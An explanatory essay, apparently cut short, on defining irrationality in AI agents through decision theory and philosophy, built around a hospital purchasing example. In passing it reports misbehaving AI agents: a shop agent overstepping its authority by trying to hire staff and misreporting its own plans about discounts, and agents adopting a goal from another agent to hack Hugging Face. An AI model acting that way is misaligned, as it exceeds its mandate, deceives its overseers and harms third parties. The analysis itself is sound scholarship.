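# Defining and measuring irrationality in artificial agents

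## Agents, beliefs, goals and mandates: the terms needed

An artificial agent is irrational when its conduct conflicts with its own beliefs, with axioms of consistent choice, or with the goal or task that somebody gave it. This definition draws mostly on ideas that economists, philosophers and psychologists developed for humans. Researchers now apply these ideas to software that acts with little supervision, especially agents built on language models, which are programs trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Such agents buy goods, write code and answer customers, and their owners want to know whether an odd decision is a mistake and, if so, what kind.

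Suppose a hospital uses an artificial agent for purchasing. On Tuesday a manager tells it to get 1,000 masks by Friday at the lowest cost, from approved suppliers only. Two approved suppliers have masks in stock. Alder charges 400 dollars for 1,000 and Birch charges 520, and the agent orders from Birch.

Whether the order was irrational depends on what the agent thought was likely and what it was trying to achieve. The order looks wrong because the manager asked for the lowest cost and the hospital paid 120 dollars more than Alder's price. It could also turn out badly in other ways, for instance if Birch's van breaks down. Neither is enough to make it irrational. The agent may have read that Alder was running late, in which case paying more was sensible. Or it may have seen no difference in reliability and simply favoured whichever supplier answers its emails fastest. The order is the same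 in both cases.

### Policies, beliefs and expected utility

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the usual notation. At step $t$ the world is in a state $z_t$ that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation $x_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The history $h_t = (x_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, x_t)$ contains everything the agent has seen and done before choosing $a_t$. Its policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the rule, possibly random, for choosing an action given the history. For the purchasing agent, the history includes the manager's instruction, the two prices and any emails it has sent. The hidden state includes whether Alder's van will arrive by Friday.

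A belief is the probability that an agent assigns to a state of the world. Say the agent starts out at 0.9 that Alder will deliver on time, and then finds a notice about delays on Alder's website. Say also that Alder posts such notices before 10% of the deliveries that come on time and 60% of those that come late. Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

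$$P(\text{on time} \mid \text{notice}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.6} = 0.6.$$

How easily an outsider can find out such a number depends on the agent's design. Kibble's *Communication Breakdown?* describes an older family of "belief-desire-intention" agents, whose beliefs are data structures that represent parts of the world and that a programmer can read directly. A language model has no such data structures, so researchers have to ask it what it believes or infer the belief from its internals or its choices.

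Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the standard of some goal. The expected utility of an action weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o).$$

Levine attaches utility to whole trajectories, so that the agent chooses among policies, but for a single order the short form is enough. Suppose that masks by Friday are worth 1,000 dollars to the hospital, that late masks are worth nothing, that the supplier keeps the money either way, and that the agent gives Birch a 0.95 chance of delivering on time. Then

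$$EU(\text{Alder}) = 0.6 \times 1000 - 400 = 200, \qquad EU(\text{Birch}) = 0.95 \times 1000 - 520 = 430.$$

On these figures, Birch was the better choice, and it remains so until the agent's probability for Alder passes 0.83. An agent that had never seen the notice and still put Alder's probability at 0.9 would calculate an expected value of 500 dollars for Alder. If it ordered from Birch, it would give up 70 dollars of expected value by its own figures.

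The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes expected utility theory as the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. It treats this as a theory of how people should decide, while classical economists often use the same formula to describe how people do decide. Calling an agent irrational requires a theory of how it should decide, because when an agent doesn't fit a description, the description may be wrong.

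### Stated goal, operative goal and mandate

The 1,000 dollars is the weak point in the arithmetic, because the manager never said what a missed Friday would cost. Someone had to supply the figure, and it matters a good deal who did.

The stated goal is the one written in the agent's instructions, or the one the agent says it has. The operative goal is the one that best explains what the agent does. The mandate is the task somebody assigned the agent, together with the limits on how it may do it. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) uses the term "agent-for" to describe an agent that serves an external purpose meaningful to somebody else. The limits matter as much as the purpose. If a third supplier, not on the approved list, offered the masks for 300 dollars, buying them would serve the goal of lowest cost but breach the mandate.

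Levine finds that talk of goals increasingly helps to describe and predict what AI agents do. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. One could object that only the people who run software have goals, and Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers.

In a language-model agent these things sit in different places, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* shows most of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer writes for a model, contained both the goal and some of the limits. The agent was to generate profits by stocking popular products, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and it was not to order much more than the machine and the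 storeroom could hold. Customers sent their requests separately, over the messaging service Slack. One wanted a tungsten cube, and many wanted discounts. The agent had to weigh these requests against its task. In the hospital, however, the manager's message *is* the task, and the rule about approved suppliers might well be in the system prompt. The location of the mandate therefore varies from one deployment to the next.

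The agent's own report is another source of evidence, but an unreliable one. After an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Profit as an operative goal explains the agent's record poorly. When a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for 15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave some stock away. Anthropic speculated that training the model to be a helpful assistant had left it too willing to grant requests. But ignorance could account for part of this. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without first finding out what they cost, and selling at a loss because of not knowing the cost is a failure of belief.

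The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) helps distinguish the two explanations. The agents ran on newer models, and the shopkeeping agent could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also reported to a second agent, the chief executive, which set sales targets and a minimum margin of 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Not knowing the cost of the stock is a poor explanation for this leniency, and an operative goal of pleasing customers is a better one. This remains an inference, because several things changed at once and both agents ran on the same underlying model.

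In the same phase, a staff member reported shoplifting, and the agent tried to hire that person as a security officer at ten dollars an hour until somebody pointed out that it had no authorization to employ people. Nobody is likely to write down such a limit in advance. A mandate can include more than the text of a prompt, which makes it harder to define.

The training process does not reveal the operative goal either. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, but Levine notes that the trained agent often does not go on pursuing that reward, especially where conditions of use differ from those of training. Behaviour alone cannot identify the goal, because the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of beliefs and goals. The order from Birch could come from an agent that wants to save money and doubts Alder, or from one that fully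 trusts Alder but prefers prompt replies.

An agent may also have the right goal and pursue it badly. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, distinguish this from having the wrong goal. They define irrational reasoning as failing to produce the responses that maximise the value the model has been aligned with, and they measure it as the gap in expected utility between a model's answers and those of a perfectly rational counterpart. In practice, the counterpart was a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On one set of conversation prompts, with a third model as judge, it scored 0.713 and the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.492. Some of the 0.221 gap may well reflect the smaller model's lack of ability, and it is not obvious that an agent is irrational for missing an answer it had no means of finding.

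### Rational belief and rational action

Philosophers have long separated epistemic rationality, which concerns what one believes, from practical rationality, which concerns what one does. The purchasing agent can fail at either. If it reads the delay notice, has every reason to revise, and stays at 0.9 for Alder, its belief is irrational whatever it then orders. Ordering from Alder would still be the right action for an agent with that belief. If it instead revises to 0.6 and orders from Alder anyway, its belief is rational but its action is not, because the order gives up 230 dollars of expected value.

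A false belief is not necessarily irrational. Levine describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as its destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. The drone is unsafe, but whether it is irrational depends on what other information it had.

Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, sharpen this point with two versions of an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In both, you want a gin and tonic and believe the glass in front of you contains one, but it contains petrol. In the first version, a barman served it when you asked for a gin and tonic, and it looks and smells right. In the second, it looks and smells like petrol, and the glass is in a mechanic's garage. In both versions, the facts count against drinking and your beliefs count in favour of it. Your evidence favours drinking in the first and refraining in the second, which matches the ordinary judgement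 that only the second drinker is irrational.

The same applies to the mask order. If Birch's warehouse flooded an hour before the agent placed the order, and nobody outside Birch knew, the order was a bad one but the agent was not irrational to place it. If the order page had a notice of the flood, the case looks much more like the garage example.

### Structural and substantive rationality

Another distinction applies to both belief and action. An agent is structurally rational when its attitudes fit together, and substantively rational when they respond to good reasons. Fogal and Worsnip illustrate the difference with Tom, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. That is already irrational, because his evidence is against it. If Tom also believes that he himself cannot fly, his evidence supports this new belief, but he seems irrational in a second way because his beliefs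 contradict one another. His brother Tim, who believes that he is Superman and that he can fly, has beliefs that are more coherent than Tom's but less supported by the evidence.

The distinction between substantive and structural irrationality also applies to conduct. Fogal and Worsnip give the example of Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, which serves no purpose and takes up her time. She knows that counting them requires keeping track, but she does not intend to keep track. Her project is substantively irrational, and she is also structurally irrational because she does not intend the means she knows her goal requires. An observer can identify the structural failure without judging whether the goal is worthwhile.

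The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) generalizes this last feature. A judge can usually spot structural irrationality without knowing the agent's situation or evidence, and without deciding which of the conflicting attitudes is wrong. This is a large practical advantage for measurement. If the purchasing agent writes in its log that Birch is the better order for the goal it is pursuing, and then orders from Alder with nothing having changed in between, the log and the order are enough to show that it was structurally irrational. Showing that its 0.6 was unreasonable would require reconstructing what it had read and arguing about what that reading supported. Philosophers mostly state the structural requirements for attitudes such as beliefs and intentions, but with software, a judge usually has to use an act, such as the order, in place of the intention.

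Not everyone accepts the distinction between structural and substantive rationality. Some philosophers, such as John Broome, reserve the word "rationality" for coherence alone. Others try to derive structural rationality from substantive rationality. They hold that attitudes clash when at least one of them must lack good reasons, whatever the agent's situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality gives a counterexample to this view that applies well to machines. Suppose the evidence permits a probability of either 0.60 or 0.61 for some claim, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 for its denial. An agent that reports 0.61 for the claim and 0.40 for the denial has given two defensible answers that add up to 1.01. A coherence test would detect this error even though each answer fits the evidence, which seems a good reason to keep both tests.

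### No agreed definition of a rational agent

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found no unified definition of a rational agent in their survey, *(Ir)rationality in AI*. In their comparison, AI researchers call an agent rational if it acts to achieve the best expected outcome, and irrational if it takes an action that does not maximise expected utility. Economists use the same test but also count inconsistent preferences as irrational. Philosophers require justification and logical consistency, in beliefs as well as actions. Psychologists disagree among themselves. Some count departures from logic and probability as biases, while others defend many of the same habits as sensible for a mind with limited time, knowledge and attention, a view called bounded rationality.

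Definitions also differ within AI. In *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) list four conditions that a rational agent must meet, without claiming that the four are enough: it grounds its decisions in fact, avoids contradicting itself, ignores irrelevant context, and can rank its options. The first condition is substantive and the second is structural. An agent that invents a supplier and then deals with it consistently breaks the first but meets the second, so a single score across all four would not show which kind of failing it had.

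Part of the disagreement comes from using one theory for several purposes. Kibble reports that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a theory of rationality should guide action, assess it, and explain or predict it, and that decision theory cannot do all three at once. An engineer who builds the purchasing agent wants a theory to guide its choices, while an auditor who reviews its orders wants one to assess them.

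Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, while people judge the output as they would judge human speech, so a model can do well at what it learned to do and still look irrational to a reader. This applies less to an agent whose later training rewarded finished tasks. Even then, what the training rewarded may differ from what the hospital asked for, so an order can succeed by one standard and fail by the other.

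## Irrational action as conflict with beliefs, axioms or purpose

An action is irrational relative to a standard if it conflicts with that standard, given what the agent had available when it acted. The standard can be the agent's beliefs, a set of axioms, or the agent's purpose. An action can meet one standard and violate another, so anyone who calls an action irrational has to say which standard they are using.

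This definition combines parts from separate literatures. The belief clause comes from philosophy, where acting against one's better judgement is called akrasia. The axiom clause comes from economics. *Most Minds are Irrational*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a shopper who would pay two dollars for a candy bar but sell it for one, and so loses a dollar on each round of buying and selling, whatever the money was for. The purpose clause appears in another LessWrong discussion, *Why will an AGI be rational?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), which informally defines rationality as acting consistently with some purpose. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) has a numerical version that compares each action with a "perfectly rational action".

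Whether a choice is irrational depends on what the agent had available. A blog post, *definition of rationality* (2011), proposes showing the decision maker an analysis of the decision, with no new information, and seeing whether she regrets her choice. Regret over a mistake in adding up the prices would count, but regret over a flood at Birch's warehouse wouldn't, because news of the flood would be new information. The test doesn't limit how long the analysis may be, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes doubts about whether an inconsistency is irrational when only a complex proof would expose it. Time and computing power should therefore count as part of what the agent had available. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe bounded optimality, a standard that an agent meets if it does at least as well as any other agent with the same computing resources.

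In symbols, let $EU_{p,u}(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ under probabilities $p$ and utilities $u$. The action conflicts with the agent's beliefs if some other available action $a'$ satisfies

$$EU_{p,u}(a') > EU_{p,u}(a),$$

where $p$ and $u$ are the agent's own. It conflicts with the purpose if the inequality holds when $p$ is what the available evidence supports and $u$ comes from the goal in question, or if the action breaks a limit in the mandate. The axiom clause needs neither $p$ nor $u$. A set of choices conflicts with transitivity, for example, if the choices run in a circle, so that no single ranking fits them all.

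"Purpose" can mean the operative goal or the mandate, and a judge has to say which. Levine asks for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, but researchers still lack them. Until they have them, a verdict under the belief or purpose clause is only as reliable as the estimate of $p$ and $u$ it uses.

### One violation of each clause

Suppose Alder has sold out and a third approved supplier, Cedar, matches Birch's price of 520 dollars. Both can deliver on Thursday, so an order from either would satisfy the manager. The agent writes in its log that Birch is the better choice because its boxes fit the hospital's shelves, then orders from Cedar although nothing has changed. This order conflicts only with the agent's beliefs.

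Now add a fourth approved supplier, Dogwood, with the same price and delivery date. The agent compares the suppliers in pairs. It picks Birch over Cedar, Cedar over Dogwood, and Dogwood over Birch, and each time it picks the one it judges better at that moment. Whichever it buys from in the end, the manager gets what she asked for. But no ranking of the suppliers fits all three choices, so the agent has broken an axiom. No single choice is at fault here, which is why this clause usually applies to a set of actions. (If the agent had placed an order after each comparison and paid a fee to cancel the last one, it would have failed its purpose too.)

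An agent can act against its purpose without acting against its beliefs or violating the axioms. Suppose the agent orders masks from Birch, firmly believing that Birch will deliver overnight, as it always has. The order page, which the agent has loaded, gives Monday as the delivery date. The order is the best one given the agent's beliefs, and a single order cannot show circular preferences. But it fails the agent's purpose because the masks will arrive too late, and the agent had the delivery date available.

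Some philosophers have proposed that structurally irrational attitudes are those that expose an agent to a sure loss, as the candy-bar shopper's do. This might replace the three clauses with a single, deeper one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is no obvious way to exploit somebody who merely acts against their better judgement. It is also unclear why a hypothetical loss should make anyone irrational, since it may only reveal an irrationality that was already there.

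The axiom clause needs care because not every formal inconsistency is a fault. In the preface paradox, an author believes each claim in her book but believes that the book contains at least one error. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet holding them seems sensible. A purchasing agent that checks 500 entries in a stock list is in the same position. If it gives each entry a 0.99 chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is right is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%. An auditor would find a contradiction when scoring the agent on yes-or-no beliefs, but not when asking it for probabilities.

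### Akrasia

Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, adapts four conditions for akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, from the philosopher Robert Audi. A person acts akratically if she does something intentionally, has judged an alternative better, has not abandoned that judgement, and is aware that she made it and still holds it. In Sullivan-Bissett's example, Fred has a meeting and knows rain is likely. He judges it better to take his umbrella, but leaves it at home because it is bright pink and clashes with his new suit. If he had forgotten it, his action would still have been inconsistent with his judgement, but it would not have been akratic.

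The order from Cedar looks like a case of akrasia if the agent placed it on purpose. A software fault that swapped two supplier codes would be closer to Fred's forgetting. Awareness is harder to establish in a machine. A language model works from a limited stretch of text, its context window. Without settling whether the model is conscious, a judge can at least check whether the log entry about Birch was still in that window when the agent ordered. If the entry had dropped out, the agent no longer had access to its earlier judgement.

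Some philosophers have denied that akrasia is possible, arguing that anyone who really judged the alternative better would choose it. According to Sullivan-Bissett, Donald Davidson replied by distinguishing a judgement relative to the considerations an agent has weighed from the unconditional judgement that prompts action. A rational agent moves from the first to the second by following what Davidson called the principle of continence, which is to do what one judges best on all the available relevant reasons, while an akratic agent fails to follow it.

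Engineers can build such a gap into a robot unintentionally. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes "belief incoherence" in robots with two internal decision makers. A local policy reacts to the latest sensor readings, while a global planner plans the whole route using broader but sometimes older information. In one example, a shallow strip of risky ground lies across the upper route to the goal. From the same starting square, the local policy recommends stepping up into the strip, and the planner recommends stepping right to go around it. If the robot always follows the most recent recommendation, it starts the detour, cuts back towards the strip, and starts the detour again. Neither component acts against its own estimate. The conflict with beliefs appears only if one attributes beliefs to the robot as a whole, so anyone applying the belief clause to a system with several parts has to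 decide whether to consider the beliefs of each part or those of the whole system.

Philosophers also dispute whether akrasia is always irrational. Audi describes John, a father who believes in strict punishment and judges that he should keep his daughter at home on Saturday, but then cannot face it and lets her go. John also believes that he must be a reasonable parent, and he knows that the punishment would hurt her and make her rebel. Audi concludes that John's action is akratic but not irrational, because his reasons as a whole support letting her go better than they support his judgement.

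The purchasing agent could similarly give far too much weight to one late delivery and conclude that Birch is the better order, but then order from Alder, which the full delivery record favours. The order would conflict with the agent's judgement but serve its purpose. An evaluator using relative standards can report both facts without choosing between them.

### Means-end coherence and wide scope

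An agent can be means-end incoherent without making any judgement about what is best. Talia, for example, meant to count the blades of grass but did not intend to keep track. The purchasing agent would be incoherent in the same way if it reserved masks at Birch, noted that the reservation lapses unless it pays by noon on Wednesday, and kept the goal of getting the masks, but left the payment out of its plan.

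When attitudes conflict like this, it is not obvious which of them should change. Philosophers mostly discuss the question for akrasia, but the same points apply to means and ends. Write $B(O\Phi)$ for believing that one ought to do $\Phi$, $I\Phi$ for intending to do it, and $R$ for "rationality requires". The narrow-scope and wide-scope readings are

$$B(O\Phi) \rightarrow R(I\Phi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R\big(B(O\Phi) \rightarrow I\Phi\big).$$

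The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality therefore requires her to intend to do so. On the wide-scope reading, which John Broome and Alex Worsnip defend, rationality only forbids having the belief without the intention. Ava can comply by giving up the belief, which is surely what she should do. Similarly, the purchasing agent can resolve its conflict by paying, by dropping the goal, or by revising its belief that payment is necessary.

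Niko Kolodny and others object that these repairs are not equally good. Forming an intention because you believe you ought to act seems more rational than dropping the belief merely because you lack the intention. If the purchasing agent notices that it hasn't planned to pay and concludes that payment can't have been necessary, the conflict disappears, but for a bad reason. Defenders of wide scope reply that a separate rule forbids basing a belief on such grounds. Kolodny holds that rational requirements apply to processes such as reasoning, not to states at a moment. Even an auditor who doesn't fully accept his view would need a record of the order of events to detect the bad repair, because a snapshot taken after the agent has revised its belief would show nothing wrong.

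An agent with a mandate is not free to drop its goal, because somebody else assigned it. Kieran Setiya has used a similar point against the wide-scope view. If Ava is psychologically unable to give up her belief, she can become coherent only by forming the terrible intention, so the unwanted requirement to form it seems to return. The result is much less troubling for a legitimate purchasing task, because the hospital wants the agent to pay, find real evidence that it needn't, or tell the manager that it cannot do the job.

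### False beliefs, bad goals and disobedience

An agent can do harm without conflicting with any of its beliefs. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) models an AI system that has a mistaken picture of the world. An objective process determines the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, while the agent works with its own set of candidate models. After seeing a large amount of data from its own policy, the agent settles on a stable set of these models and chooses a best response to them. However, its actions determine what data it sees. A purchasing agent that wrongly believes the supplier Alder is unreliable, and so always orders from Birch, gets no deliveries from Alder that could correct it. Every order is the best one given its beliefs, and the mistake could last for years. Such an agent would benefit from better data but not from training to be more consistent.

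A bad goal does not make an agent irrational under the belief or axiom clause. Sullivan-Bissett notes that a desire can be irrational because it gets in the way of other goals, but that philosophers dispute whether a desire can be irrational in itself. Hume denied that it can. The opening definition in *Why will an AGI be rational?* counts an agent as more rational the more consistently it serves a single purpose. A commenter points out that a machine that only makes paperclips would then be more rational than one that also tries to keep humans alive. Few people would prefer the first machine, so a high rationality score does not show that an agent's goal is good.

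Disobedience is harder to separate from irrationality, because a disobedient act also conflicts with a standard, the mandate. Two agents might each buy masks for 300 dollars from the supplier that is not on the approved list. One has low cost as its operative goal and treats the list as an obstacle. The other has adopted the rule about approved suppliers but fails to check the list, which it could have opened. Both orders are irrational relative to the mandate, but only the careless agent is irrational relative to its own goal. The disobedient agent may be coherent, and making it more coherent could make it more dangerous.

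An agent can also adopt a goal that no person gave it. Levine mentions an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and they adopted it. Whether they pursued this goal rationally is a separate question from whether they should have accepted it.

### Incompetence

The LessWrong exchange ends with a proposal to make the definition much narrower. The original poster had suggested measuring rationality by the simplicity of the utility function needed to explain an agent's actions. After objections, he decided to separate what an agent does from what it wants. On his new view, an agent is irrational only if its wants are inconsistent with each other. If its actions are inconsistent with its wants, it is "merely incompetent". The Mises Institute reports a similar position from praxeology, the Austrian school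 of economics' theory of human action. Praxeology regards all human action as rational, but accepts that people can choose the wrong means.

The proposal has some merit. An agent that cannot compare two prices needs more ability, and calling it irrational adds little. The proposal also fits the axiom clause well, since an agent with cyclic preferences has a problem that more skill in pursuing them would not solve.

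But the proposal classifies the order from Cedar poorly. That agent had just worked out that Birch was better. Calling its order incompetence groups it with the agent that cannot compare prices, although the two probably need different remedies. The proposal also leaves out beliefs. An agent may have consistent wants even if its probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to 1.01. And the proposal is hard to apply when an agent's wants have to be inferred from its actions, because a circle of choices could result from either inconsistent wants or the clumsy pursuit of consistent ones.

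A better way to distinguish irrationality from incompetence is to ask whether the agent could have done better with the information and resources it had. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi draw on a distinction from psychology between competence, what a system knows and can do, and performance, what it demonstrates on a given occasion. This distinction suggests a test. If an agent gets a price comparison wrong during a task, an evaluator can give it the same comparison several times without the rest of the task. If it then nearly always answers correctly, lack of ability is unlikely to explain the original failure. If it still gets the answer wrong, incompetence is the better explanation.

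### Exploration, randomised choices and changing goals

An action can look irrational on its own but be sensible as part of a policy. In reinforcement learning, an agent often has to try actions that seem inferior to find out what they lead to. Under a common method, $\varepsilon$-greedy, the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the best action known so far.

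Suppose the hospital needs masks every week, and an order from Birch is worth 430 dollars, as before. A newly approved supplier, Elm, charges 400. It is equally likely to be good, with a 0.95 chance of delivering on time, or bad, with a 0.3 chance. One order from Elm is then worth

$$0.5 \times (950 - 400) + 0.5 \times (300 - 400) = 225,$$

which is 205 dollars less than an order from Birch. Suppose also that a single trial would settle which kind of supplier Elm is. If it is good, every later order gains 120 dollars, and if it is bad, the agent goes back to Birch. The expected gain is 60 dollars for each later order, so the trial pays for itself if there are at least four of them.

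The order from Elm therefore serves the purpose if the manager needs a year's supply of masks, but conflicts with it if the manager needs 1,000 masks by Friday, just once, and has no use for the experiment. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi likewise argue that a longer-term motivation can make random exploration rational, though they add that such exploration is often inefficient because the agent keeps returning to situations it has already seen. By contrast, *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* takes a "local and immediate" perspective and is mainly concerned with agents in deployment. That choice makes sense where the agent is supposed to have finished learning, but a step-by-step score could penalise an agent that still has good reason to explore.

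Randomness can also be useful against an opponent. Suppose each delivery comes in two crates, the hospital has time to count only one, and a dishonest supplier may leave one crate short. If the agent always chooses the first crate, the supplier can safely cheat on the second. If the agent chooses either crate with equal probability, it catches the supplier half the time, whichever crate is short. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. It often forms part of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

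In such an equilibrium, both crates are equally good choices for the agent, so counting either is consistent with its beliefs. An observer who saw it count the first crate on Monday and the second on Tuesday might wrongly record an inconsistent preference. The purpose clause applies here to the policy, because a fixed pattern that the supplier could learn would defeat the purpose even though no single count would look odd.

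An agent's goal can change halfway through a task. Suppose the agent orders from Alder on Tuesday because the manager wants the lowest cost. On Wednesday she writes that patients are arriving early and speed now matters more than cost, so the agent cancels the order and buys from Birch instead. Its record shows a reversed preference, but each choice was right for the purpose at the time. A standard for judging the agent must therefore specify both the purpose and when it applied.

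Philosophers disagree about which rational requirements hold at a single moment and which extend over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one argument for requirements that extend over time, which is that limited beings need time to adjust their attitudes and nobody should criticise them for a reasonable delay. How long is reasonable seems to depend on the agent and the circumstances. An agent whose order went out a second after the manager's message arrived was hardly irrational, but one that was still ordering by the old goal on Thursday would be. The entry also reports fairly wide support for a requirement not to abandon intentions arbitrarily, which an agent would violate if it switched to Birch with no message from anyone.

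Gargano, in *Artificial Emotional Intelligence*, takes a more lenient view of such shifts. In his model an agent's utility is a weighted sum,

$$u(s,t) = \sum_{p} k_p(t)\, \bar{u}_p(s,t),$$

where $s$ is the state of the environment, $\bar{u}_p$ is the utility that preference $p$ assigns to it, and the weight $k_p(t)$ can change over time. An agent dominated by anger may smash a phone, which it would not do once calm. Gargano calls this irrational in the sense of self-contradiction, but he holds that the agent is still rational because it always maximises its utility at the time. This works for an agent that answers only to itself. If the purchasing agent's weight on cost drifted for no reason that the manager gave, it would still be maximising something, but it would no longer be doing its job.

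### Hallucinations and the four conditions

The four conditions that Jiang and colleagues set for rational agents overlap only partly with the three clauses. Logical consistency, which for them includes making the same decision when a problem is restated in an equivalent form, belongs mostly with the axioms. So does the ability to rank options, although they also expect the agent to select the option it most prefers given the expected outcomes, which depends on its beliefs. Ignoring irrelevant context is also a consistency condition, but judging what is irrelevant requires knowing the goal. A manager buying masks can ignore delivery dates if only the lowest price matters, but not if the masks are needed by Friday.

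No condition on their list mentions an assigned task. An agent that bought from the unapproved supplier for 300 dollars could meet all four.

They require decisions to be grounded in fact, so they classify hallucinations, which are false or misleading statements without that grounding, as the mark of an irrational agent. This seems too simple. Suppose the purchasing agent reports that Birch's masks have a safety certificate when they do not. If the agent relied on an official register that wrongly listed the certificate, its belief is false but reasonable. If a document in its context window showed that the certificate had expired, the belief goes against available evidence, and an order that relies on it is irrational relative to the agent's purpose. If the agent thought the certificate was unlikely to exist but reported it as a fact, the report conflicts with its own beliefs, assuming that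 it aims to tell the truth.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi extend their point about text prediction to hallucinations, which they count as perceived irrationality. An invented certificate can be likely text, but the hospital did not ask for likely text.

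## Whether any behaviour can be called irrational

The verdicts on the purchasing agent so far have assumed that somebody knows what the agent was after. If a judge may choose the goal after seeing the conduct, there is always some goal that the conduct serves perfectly. This suggests an argument that nothing is ever irrational:

1. For every deterministic policy, there is a utility function over whole histories that the policy maximises.
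2. An agent is irrational only if it maximises no utility function.
3. So no agent is irrational.

Premise 1 is a theorem with a very short proof, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy $\pi$ and award one point whenever the agent does what $\pi$ would do:

$$U_\pi(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

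Under $U_\pi$, the policy $\pi$ scores a point at every step and no other policy can score more, so $\pi$ maximises $U_\pi$. The version of this function for whole histories gives a utility of 1 to the history that the policy produces and 0 to the rest. Random policies also maximise some utility function, because every policy maximises a function that gives all histories the same utility.

Suppose the purchasing agent orders masks from Birch for 520 dollars, pays 30 to cancel, orders from Cedar at the same price, pays another 30 to cancel, and goes back to Birch. Nothing else has changed, and the hospital has paid 580 dollars for masks it could have had for 520. The agent still gets a perfect score under a function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of orders and cancellations and 0 to any other. An agent that kept its first order would score 0 under the same function.

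Axioms of consistent choice don't rule out the construction. The best-known set, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, mostly concerns choices between lotteries. Shah points out that in a deterministic world these axioms require only transitive preferences, and an observer who sees a single history unfold can always rank that history first. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. Shah was making a narrower point than one about rationality in general, that coherence alone does not make an AI system goal-directed. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that his argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness.

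The mistake is in premise 2. An action is irrational relative to a particular standard, and a function that favours the cancellations isn't the agent's or the manager's just because it exists. $U_\pi$ also can't be used to criticise the agent, because nobody can write it down without first knowing what the agent will do. If an auditor builds it from Tuesday's record alone, it rewards the agent for having that record and gives the same value to anything that happens on Wednesday.

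Even if we reject premise 2, $U_\pi$ still looks like a perfect candidate for the operative goal, because it fits everything an agent does. Anyone who claims that an agent failed by its own standards therefore needs a reason to exclude such functions.

### Utility over outcomes only

The most direct restriction is to make utility depend only on the final outcome. An agent could then no longer value a sequence of cancellations for its own sake. The agent's circular choices among Birch, Cedar and Dogwood would also count as a violation again, if the only thing that matters is which supplier's masks arrive.

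A single order is still easy to explain as rational. A utility function can assign any values to outcomes, so an agent that paid 580 dollars may have wanted the hospital to have less money, which is an odd goal but still one about outcomes.

Under this restriction, some sensible behaviour also counts as irrational. Another essay from AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has exploited a customer who flew out and then home again. Much like the candy-bar shopper, she ended up where she started, minus the fares, but she wanted the trip. The essay suggests that a creature that only twitches might also care about whole histories, in which case twitching could be exactly what it wants.

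A utility function that depends only on masks and money cannot represent the purchasing agent's approved list, because masks from an unapproved supplier may be identical to Birch's. One could add "bought from an approved supplier" to the description of the outcome, but one could also add "bought when Cedar was the alternative". Buying from Birch rather than Cedar and buying from Birch rather than Dogwood would then be different outcomes, and the preferences would no longer form a circle. So the restriction works only once someone has decided which differences between outcomes count, and the agent's choices don't determine that.

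### Simple utility functions

Perhaps a judge should allow utility over histories but prefer simple functions. "Get masks by Friday at the lowest cost" is short, whereas $U_\pi$ takes about as long to write down as the policy itself. The original poster in *Why will an AGI be rational?* argued that if the function has to be very complex, there is no good explanation of the actions and the agent is behaving somewhat randomly. The poster later gave up this measure.

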